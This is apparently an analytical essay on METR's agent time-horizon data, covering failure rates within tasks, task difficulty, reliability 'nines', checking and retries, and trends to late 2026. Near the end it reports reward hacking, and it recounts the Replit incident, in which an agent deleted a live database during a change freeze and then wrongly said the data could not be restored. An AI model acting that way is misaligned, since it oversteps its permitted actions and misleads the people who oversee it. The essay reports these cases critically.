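METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, so nobody has observed the failure rate falling within a single task. Pooling the tasks into one curve can make the rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task, as Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

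Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is then a constant 0.09 per hour on easy tasks and a constant 0.69 per hour on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Failure rate per hour implied by the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
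| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 0.30 |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 0.14 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 0.09 |

The implied failure rate falls by about 70% even though neither group's rate changes. On one-hour tasks, the agent still succeeds at many of the hard ones, but that success drops quickly as tasks get longer. By eight hours it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so any further decline in success has to come from the easy ones.

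Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences in difficulty between tasks can completely explain METR's curves, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. This holds when an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which means that β in METR's formula is at most 1. The same curves could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises from beginning to end. Measuring the curves more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict exactly the same curves.

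A κ below 1 is therefore not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant failure rate, and the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, a little lower than Hamilton found for leading models.

### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs of each task contain information that the curve leaves out. In the two-group example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is about 55%, the average of 0.92² and 0.50². The success rate on two-hour tasks is the same because, at a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

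If the failure rate changed during a task, an agent's chance of completing one two-hour run would differ from its chance of completing two one-hour runs. With a rising rate, the two-hour run would be riskier because its second hour would be more dangerous than its first. With a falling rate, it would be safer. Comparing how often two short runs both succeed with how often one run of twice the length succeeds can therefore show whether the rate rises or falls, even when tasks differ in difficulty.

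Zhao's model gives each task a difficulty Z and sets the chance of success at e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a time scale. The exponent k describes the failure rate within a task, as κ does for the pooled curve. Squaring the chance of success doubles Z(t/s)^k, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k). Two successes at length t are thus as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t, which is twice the length if k is 1, less than twice if k is above 1, and more than twice if k is below 1.

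Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, one for the original task suite and the other for the enlarged suite. No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that implies a falling failure rate. The strongest result came from five models in the older release: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their estimates of k ranged from 2.3 to 4.1, and all five intervals lay in the range that implies a rising rate. For GPT-5, succeeding twice on a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once on a 74-minute task.

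The results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten leading models had enough runs from separate batches, and three of those five had intervals that indicated a rising rate. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten models had such an interval.

The method also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Runs of the same task have to be independent once its difficulty is fixed. A server fault that hit several runs at once would make their results agree for a reason other than the task's difficulty, so Zhao compared runs from separate batches. The spread of difficulty also has to be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's formula has to describe the single-run curve.

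The most important assumption here is that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks tend to be harder kinds of task, a k above 1 means only that difficulty grows faster than human time. An agent that always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others would have an extremely large k, even if it never got worse as it worked. Zhao's high estimates of k could therefore come from agents that deteriorate during a task or from obstacles that stop them every time.

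### How often runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian checked how often an agent's runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, and runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. (The figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.) In METR's data, it happened 83% of the time.

Agents that handle customer requests show a similar pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a benchmark of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts and completed 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, GPT-4o would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times.

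Particular tasks thus seem to account for more of the failures than random slips do. Progress can also come through large gains on individual tasks. In its March note, METR listed six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always solve. Opus 4.5 never solved three of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of those three every time and another 83% of the time, but never solved the third. On the other three tasks, the success rate rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%.

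Such changes can move the horizon a lot. Excluding all the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all the difference to a few AI research tasks, and suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

The agreement between runs supports the long-tail view's claim that agents fail on particular things, but it doesn't show that those things are rare. The statistical studies used data on how long each task takes people and which agents had solved it, but they didn't measure how often agents had met similar situations in training. A common but difficult task would produce the same repeated failures.

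Some of the agreement between runs may have little to do with ability. A faulty scoring script would mark every correct solution as a failure. An agent that almost always chooses the same action in the same circumstances would repeat a careless mistake in every run, so it would seem unable to do the task.

An agent may also refuse to try. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 0% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. That range had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that the model failed because developers are cautious about teaching models to hack. A developer could remove such an obstacle by changing its policy.

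Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which fits the long-tail view less well. If every minute of work brought the same risk of an unfamiliar situation, an agent that solved 90% of two-minute tasks would solve only 21% of 30-minute tasks. But the extra 28 minutes apparently added little risk.

The flat stretch could be an accident of which tasks METR included. Errors in the human times could also hide part of a real slope, although probably not all of it. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and the flat stretch covers a factor of 15. Including the flat stretch in the curve also improved predictions on tasks held out of the fit, but mostly for older agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Because the stretch ends at 30 minutes, it is weak evidence about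 projects that take days or weeks.

### How easy and hard tasks distort the estimates

Agents do make some random slips. In a METR note, Alexander Barry found that they occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, where the formula predicts almost certain success. These failures have a surprisingly large effect on horizons. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

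Because the formula has only one slope, accounting for a few failures on very easy tasks makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Hamilton and Ord interpreted a shallow curve as a falling failure rate, so part of that apparent fall may come from failures on easy tasks.

Errors in the human task times can also flatten the curve. When Barry tried to correct for them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by roughly 25% to 40%, though he considered the correction very uncertain. One of the original horizon paper's main authors had already warned, in a January 2026 note for METR, that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

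Differences between tasks matter even more at higher reliability levels. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on two thirds of one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. Its chance of success is 95% on a typical one-hour task but only 70% on a randomly chosen one. Its 80% horizon is therefore longer than an hour if defined by the typical task, but shorter if defined by average success across tasks.

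Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated horizons for both a randomly chosen task and a task of average difficulty, using a model that gives each task its own difficulty. At 80% success, the horizon for a randomly chosen task was roughly a tenth of METR's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was less than one minute, compared with 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and METR's published figure of 15 minutes.

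Moss first described METR's figures as horizons for typical tasks, but withdrew the description after METR staff objected that their curve already pools easy and hard tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's, which put the 80% horizons of leading AI models at about twice METR's figures. The statistician suspected that errors in estimated task lengths were showing up in Moss's model as differences in difficulty. Such errors could be large, because only about five of the 30 longest tasks had lengths based on human attempts.

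A tenfold correction isn't justified, because one model gives much shorter 80% horizons and another gives longer ones. But if hard tasks cause most failures, raising an agent's reliability from 50% to 80% requires it to solve tasks it now fails almost every time, not just to be more careful on tasks it can already do.

### Experiments that vary length directly

A researcher can avoid the problem of mixed tasks by making a single task longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed, didn't have to plan, and repeated the same kind of step throughout.

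All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but their success fell quickly over the task. Even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. No step in this task was rare or hard, so a success rate that falls with task length is not by itself evidence of a long tail.

The error rate per step also rose during the task. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the record did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, which shows that the models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier answers contained mistakes.

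Larger models handled a long record of their earlier answers better, but errors in that record still made them less accurate. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training on task success may have made these models less likely to continue whatever pattern is in front of them. The reasoning models also didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

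Reasoning also increased the number of steps models could complete. When asked to do many additions in a single turn, large models that had to answer directly couldn't manage more than six at 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

Some of the past growth in task horizons may therefore have come from agents making fewer slips, without learning to handle new kinds of situation. That possibility supports the long-tail objection in one respect, because once slips are rare, further growth has to come mostly from getting past obstacles. The experiment doesn't show how much of METR's trend came from each source.

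It is also much simpler than real work. The score gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which an agent writing software can often do. But the researchers found that errors also led to further errors in three more realistic agent benchmarks, including one that simulates online shopping.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four artificial tasks. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-link chains but only 13% of 16-link chains. At a constant failure rate per link, it would have completed 0.87², or 76%, of the longer ones. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, below the 45% expected at a constant rate.

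In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after their first error. These results agree with those of Sinha and colleagues, but for current agents they mainly show that a rising failure rate is possible. Mittal's projections to longer tasks are unreliable because Mittal combines an average accuracy of 61% per step with a success rate of 42% over eight steps, although 0.61⁸ is only 2%.

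Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for agents. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to at least two hours. On software tasks, the average score, which included credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

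The groups contained different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, it suggests that longer tasks don't always contain more rare situations. Some jobs may take people a long time because they involve repeating familiar operations, so the extra hours add few rare situations.

### Human success curves

People's success also falls as METR's tasks get longer. Ord read the human data as showing that people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of those around 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, since 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.) Hamilton's κ of 0.37 for humans gives 22% at 12 hours.

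One explanation for this slower decline is that people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. If so, an agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would still do worse on much longer projects. For tasks 16 times as long as that horizon, the Weibull curves give a success rate of 14% for people and 2.6% for an agent with a κ of 0.6. Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had reached a time scale similar to that of humans, but their success rates still fell faster as tasks got longer.

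Unlike an agent's curve, the human curve combines people of different abilities as well as tasks of different difficulty, so it would fall slowly even if each person had a constant failure rate on each task. Repeated runs can separate these effects in agents but not in people, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. So the gap between the human and agent curves is weak evidence that agents run into more situations they can't handle.

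## How much reliability driving and agent work demand

The long-tail objection assumes that mishandling one rare situation ruins the whole task. That is nearly true in driving when the mistake causes a crash. But a programmer can often notice a mistake, undo it and carry on, and an agent that recovers this way loses only some time.

Better recovery extends the horizon just as much as fewer mistakes do. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake every six hours of human task time and recovers from 90% of them. It fails once every 60 hours, which gives it a 50% horizon of about one work week. If it recovered from 95%, its horizon would double even if it made just as many mistakes.

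### Converting a 50% horizon to higher reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why people still did so many ten-minute tasks themselves when the best agents had horizons of an hour. Part of his answer was that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, though he was unsure of the right figure. METR puts the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot.

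The horizon at a higher success rate p follows from the 50% horizon h and an assumed success curve. With a constant failure rate, it is

h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

and with METR's formula, it is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 99% reliability, the first expression gives a horizon of 0.0145h, or 1/69 of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.8, the second gives h/99^1.25, or 1/312 of the 50% horizon. The table shows both expressions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, along with the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range for leading models.

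| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | METR's formula, β = 0.8 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 7.1 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 26 seconds | 3 seconds |

The columns differ by a factor of two at 80% and by a factor of 17 at 99%, so the answer depends largely on the choice of curve. The curves still disagree when both are fitted to the same data. Kwa and colleagues measured a four- to sixfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons. That gap implies 99% horizons 99 to 380 times shorter than the 50% ones under METR's formula, and 180 to 810 times shorter under a Weibull curve.

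Estimates of the slope are also noisy. Zhao's fit for GPT-5 has a β of 1.11, which would make the 99% horizon only 63 times shorter than the 50% horizon. But when METR tested its curves on tasks left out of the fit, one shared slope predicted better than a separate slope for each model, so much of the difference in slope between models is probably noise.

According to METR's January note, measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and the whole suite had only about 170. Even with 300 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three, and three failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Faulty tasks would be a bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every agent would score at most 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

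Some high-reliability horizons may not exist. One of the alternative curves in METR's March note never rises above a 99.5% success rate, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail one in 100 to 200 trivial tasks. On that curve, no agent has a 99.9% horizon, and by the same reasoning neither does a person working alone. Organizations that need such reliability get it by having people check each other's work, as when a bank requires two signatures for a large transfer.

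People are therefore an awkward standard for agents. Ho notes that the people who attempted METR's one-hour tasks succeeded only about half the time. But many failed because they lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the way METR paid them encouraged some to give up early. A commenter on *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper* suggested that it would be fairer to tell both experts and agents to keep testing until they were very confident they had succeeded.

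The growth rate of high-reliability horizons is easier to predict than their length. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same pace, METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. A stricter requirement would then delay each milestone by a fixed number of doublings, which could still take a long time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* forecasts a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty, but in October 2030 for a randomly chosen task.

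### Karpathy's march of nines

The best-known argument that reliability will hold agents back comes from Karpathy's October 2025 interview with Patel. Karpathy described the development of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third. Each nine takes about the same amount of work, so most of the work may remain after an impressive demonstration. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, and said more remained.

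He expected the same in software wherever mistakes are costly. An error in production code can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he called the potential harm from software "almost unbounded". He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let AI write casual programs without examining the code closely. He also thought software engineering might be harder than driving in some ways, because it covers many more kinds of activity.

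Karpathy's rule is compatible with exponential growth in the task horizon. Each nine cuts failures to a tenth, which takes 3.3 halvings. If the failure rate is constant during a task, each halving doubles the horizon. A nine would therefore take 23 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, and 12 months at the recent 3.6 months. Ord's estimate of two years per nine comes from the original doubling time. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which would mean its failures halved every six to nine months.

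The march of nines therefore predicts a delay, but the trend could still stay straight. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, or 30 months after under METR's formula with a β of 0.8. If agents reached a one-year horizon at 50% success in mid-2028, they would reach it at 99% between spring 2030 and early 2031.

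Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is also more optimistic than the model of a learner that has to see every kind of situation. With a moderately heavy tail (an a of 1), that learner needs 100 times as much experience for each additional nine. If the rule holds, developers must be finding better ways to learn from rare situations as they go.

Agents have gained reliability quickly since the interview, at least on test tasks. The longest horizon METR had published by then was GPT-5's, about two hours and 17 minutes. The increase from there to one work week took little more than a year. It is about 17-fold, or 1.2 nines of reliability on tasks of a fixed length.

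Driving still requires more reliability than agents have. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles, or 8,300 hours at 30 miles per hour, so they complete 99.99% of one-hour drives without one. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a one-week horizon would complete 98.3% of one-hour tasks. Its failure rate per hour is about 140 times as high, and closing that gap would take 26 months at the recent pace. This comparison is unfavorable to the agent because it includes failed tasks that do no harm but only crashes serious enough to be reported. If a car's requests for remote help counted as failures, the agent would already fail less often than a Waymo.

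Patel offered another reason to expect faster progress with agents. Self-driving companies spent years building systems that could recognize objects and respond sensibly to something slightly unusual, such as a person waving traffic onto another road. Language models already have much of this common sense, so introducing them to a new field might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take a decade. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of it the models already had, since they still had many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than physical things.

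### Driving and agent work compared

Christiano had already rejected the comparison between driving and programming in 2023. He argued that driving is unusually dependent on vigilance, even for people. Most minutes are easy, but drivers must avoid mistakes in the rare difficult ones. Programmers can write tests and think carefully about their code, so they don't have to rely on a long series of unchecked snap judgments. When exceptional moments matter in other jobs, they are more often opportunities than occasions for mistakes.

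A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* went further, claiming that nines of reliability matter only for driving, because building software is more like adding to a house than completing a chain of steps. That goes too far, since a careless addition can break features that people already rely on. Christiano's description fits writing software well, while Karpathy's concern applies mostly to software already in use.

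"Agent work" covers both, so it helps to compare it with driving one feature at a time.

| Feature | Driving | Agent work that resembles driving | Agent work that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Often a second or two | Blocking an attacker who is already inside a network | Reorganizing a program before next month's release |
| Ability to retry | None after a collision | Sending a payment | Searching for a mathematical proof |
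| Checking a result | A safe trip doesn't show that the driving was safe | Deciding whether a program has any security holes | Verifying a proof by computer |
| Reversibility | Injuries can be permanent | Releasing customers' private data | Editing files when every earlier version is saved |
| Cost of one failure | Up to several lives | Taking down a hospital's records system | Breaking a prototype that nobody uses yet |
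| A human to fall back on | Remote staff, if the car can stop safely | Running servers overnight with nobody on duty | Drafting an article that an editor will read |

These features can make up for one another. A serious mistake matters much less if someone can reverse it within a minute, but retrying helps little when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. A car on a busy road has almost none of these protections, while a computer-checked proof has nearly all of them, because the mathematician can wait, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and the checker rejects every invalid step.

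Live operations, such as keeping a payment service running, are the closest to driving. The system is always in use, problems can spread within minutes, and a test copy never behaves exactly like the original. Agents have one advantage over cars, though, because they usually work several times faster than people. An emergency that feels rushed to an engineer may leave an agent time to investigate. Payments themselves are a mixed case because a bank can hold an unusual transfer for review but often can't recover the money after a fraudster has withdrawn it.

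Rare situations matter even more in security work than in driving, because attackers look for situations that a system handles badly, which seldom happens on the road. Someone who finds a flaw that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion visits can trigger it every time.

The number of agents also affects how much reliability their users need. Patel remarked that people make a driving mistake about every seven years, and that a coding agent held to the same standard would get through seven years of work much sooner because it writes code constantly. If agents caused disasters at the same hourly rate as human drivers have reportable crashes, a company running 1,000 agents, each doing 40 hours' worth of work a week, would have about five disasters a week.

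### Retries and checking

Where checking is possible, an unreliable agent can produce reliable results. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the share of failed attempts that a checker catches. The checker accepts every correct result, and the agent tries again after each rejection. An attempt then produces an accepted correct result with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The share of accepted results that are wrong is

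(1 − p)(1 − c) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

| Success per attempt | Wrong results with no checker | Checker catches 90% of failures | Checker catches 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With a checker that catches 99% of failures, an agent with a one-week horizon could do week-long tasks at 99% reliability, with only about two attempts per task. Without a checker, by the extrapolations above, it could reach that reliability only on tasks of 2 to 35 minutes. Checking can thus substitute for several years of progress in reliability.

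But the bottom row shows that a good checker isn't enough when success is very unlikely. If an agent succeeds in only 1% of attempts, half of the results that pass the same checker will be wrong. A proof checker avoids this problem because its c is 100%.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is false for many tasks. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its horizon, and the rest were split about equally between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved. Suppose it succeeds on half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, the checker catches 99% of failures, and the agent stops after eight attempts. It then delivers a correct result on 66% of tasks, a wrong one on 3% and nothing on 31%. Of the delivered results, 4.2% are wrong, compared with 1% if attempts were independent. The extra errors come mostly from the tasks it never solves,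 because each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the checker.

The checker may also be weakest in the rare situations that the long-tail objection is about. This is likely when an agent writes its own tests, since an agent that didn't think of a situation while writing the program probably won't test for it either. Suppose a tenth of an agent's failures come from rare situations, and the checker catches half of those and 99% of the others. If the agent succeeds half the time, 5.6% of accepted results would be wrong, and 85% of those errors would come from rare situations.

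One benefit of consistent results is that users can learn which tasks an agent handles well and delegate only those, much as a robotaxi can be confined to familiar streets. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. It would be four times shorter if tasks of the same length were equally difficult and the failure rate were constant. But eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of 69%, so a short clean record isn't enough for work where mistakes are serious.

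Human checking has to be quick to be worthwhile. If an agent succeeds half the time, a person will review two attempts on average for each good result, so using the agent saves labor only if reviewing an attempt takes less than half as long as doing the task. A reviewer can watch a short animation in seconds, but reviewing a change to an unfamiliar billing system may take as long as making it.

METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work agents take over. Even if an agent needs a person half as often, the remaining problems are likely to be more complicated, and each will take longer to sort out.

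### How well agents catch their own mistakes

Agents have become better at responding to errors pointed out to them, for example by a failed test. But in early 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled without clear feedback, or when they had to seek out relevant information themselves. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested later that year resisted the influence of their earlier mistakes, which is different from noticing and correcting them.

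The 2026 evidence on whether agents correct their own errors is mostly indirect. In 28 of the 36 model-task combinations Mittal tested, the best-fitting curve was one in which each extra step cuts the success rate by the same proportion. Agents that never repaired their errors would produce such a curve, but so would agents that repaired a fixed share of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. These tests don't measure self-correction directly, but an agent that can't tell a useful design from a useless one has little chance of fixing its own designs.

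Agents can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for this with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs. If specialists' scoring programs need this much review, a company's ordinary tests probably miss more failures than the people who wrote them think.

An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when an agent misjudges an unusual situation on a live system. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent later said it had panicked after seeing empty query results, but an agent's account of its own behavior is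 weak evidence about the cause. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

The agent only had to stop and ask. An unexpected empty result during a freeze on changes is unusual, but a programmer wouldn't need to have seen one before to know not to delete anything. The agent then also misjudged whether the damage was permanent, and a less persistent customer might have believed it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. That separation makes the next such mistake much less harmful, even if agents don't get better at recognizing the situation.

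### Which work has the driving problem

Agent work demands the kind of reliability driving does when a mistake takes effect before anyone can catch it and nobody can undo it afterward. Defending a network during an attack, operating a power grid and trading with a company's own money are all like this for hours at a time. In such work, a 50% horizon is little help in predicting when agents could take over. Developers will probably have to restrict the conditions agents work in, keep people on call and gain permission for more difficult conditions step by step, as Waymo did.

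In most long projects, mistakes are irreversible only at certain moments. An agent can spend months writing and testing a new payment system on copies of the data, where its mistakes waste only time and computing power. Mistakes become dangerous when it moves the customers' accounts to the new system. Suppose a 2,000-hour project contains 20 irreversible steps. For a 99% chance that all of them go right, each needs a success rate of 99.95%, far higher than anyone can measure for today's agents. But a person could spend an hour reviewing each step, which would add only 1% to the length of the project. Driving doesn't allow this kind of review, because a mistake at almost any moment could be irreversible.

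This arrangement depends on knowing in advance which steps are irreversible. Lemkin's agent gave no warning before taking one, so the safeguard has to be in the system's permissions rather than the agent's judgment. The arrangement also fails for mistakes that stay hidden, such as a security hole that someone exploits two years after the code passed every test. Security-critical software therefore shares part of the problem with driving, since a mistake can cause harm before anyone catches it, even when agents have plenty of time to write the code.

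Research that ends in a checkable result barely has this problem. A long tail of unfamiliar situations can still make the agent fail, but the failures waste only computing time. Work that is reversible but hard to judge, such as choosing a research direction or editing a long report, falls in between. A wrong choice does no sudden damage, but it can waste months before anyone notices it, and retries and tests won't help much in the meantime.

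## Has the measured trend bent so far?

If the long-tail objection is right, the growth of task horizons should slow down. So far it has sped up. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months, and the latest estimate is about 3.6 months. The newer estimates are much less certain, though, because the best agents can now solve many of the long tasks METR tests them on.

### The series from March 2025 to November 2026

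When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. The table shows some of the leading models since then. Dates are release dates, except in the last two rows, which give the month METR published its estimate.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb. 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 15 minutes |
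| o3 | Apr. 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug. 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | about 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nov. 2026 | about 40 hours | – | – |

The first four 50% horizons come from the enlarged task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, while the first three 80% horizons come from the original suite. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the work week that Faisal reports.

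METR made the January suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. This raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and narrowed the intervals around the estimates. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The new tasks also made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks can therefore change the doubling time by about a fifth, so a slowdown of that size after another suite change would be weak evidence that agents were improving more slowly.

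On the January suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The latest estimate, from November, falls between the two at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The increase from 89 days to 110 could be an early slowdown, but it could also reflect the different set of tasks Kinniment and colleagues used in November, which included much longer ones.

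Comparing individual models doesn't show whether the trend has bent either, because the estimates are too uncertain. The measured horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later, with Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.3 months. It then rose to 40 hours by November 2026, doubling every 5.2 months, which looks like a slowdown. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the second doubling time is 3.1 months, and if it was 66 hours, the horizon fell between February and November 2026.

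In April 2026, the journalist Timothy Lee asked whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). A comparison that skips Opus 4.6 suggests it was real. Lee gives GPT-5's horizon as about three hours, reflecting a correction METR made in March. From there, the best horizon would have reached 13 hours by November 2026 at the original pace of seven months per doubling, or 54 hours at 3.6 months per doubling. The reported 40 hours implies a doubling time of four months, much closer to the faster pace.

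### Why the latest estimates are so uncertain

To estimate an agent's horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and by early 2026 it was running out of longer ones. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks rated above eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The longest tasks in the suite took about 30 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was then 14.5 hours, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to eight or 20 hours.

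Better measurements would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost of each task to $32,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR relies partly on estimates of how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks in the January suite lacked usable measurements of human completion time, and the share was much higher among the longest tasks. Newsroom America reports that the tasks added in November also have estimated lengths.

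ErnestScribbler calculated that if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace each milestone would arrive a little over four months earlier or later, but the slope of the trend would not change.

An error in METR's estimates of task length would change the slope if it grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have underestimated how long its longest tasks take, and the horizon would have been growing faster than the plot shows. If weaker programmers had attempted them, the horizon would have been growing more slowly.

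Missing models can also distort the measured trend. Testing a model takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in the summer of 2026 its results page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as having no published horizon. A gap in the plot may mean only that METR had not had time to test a model.

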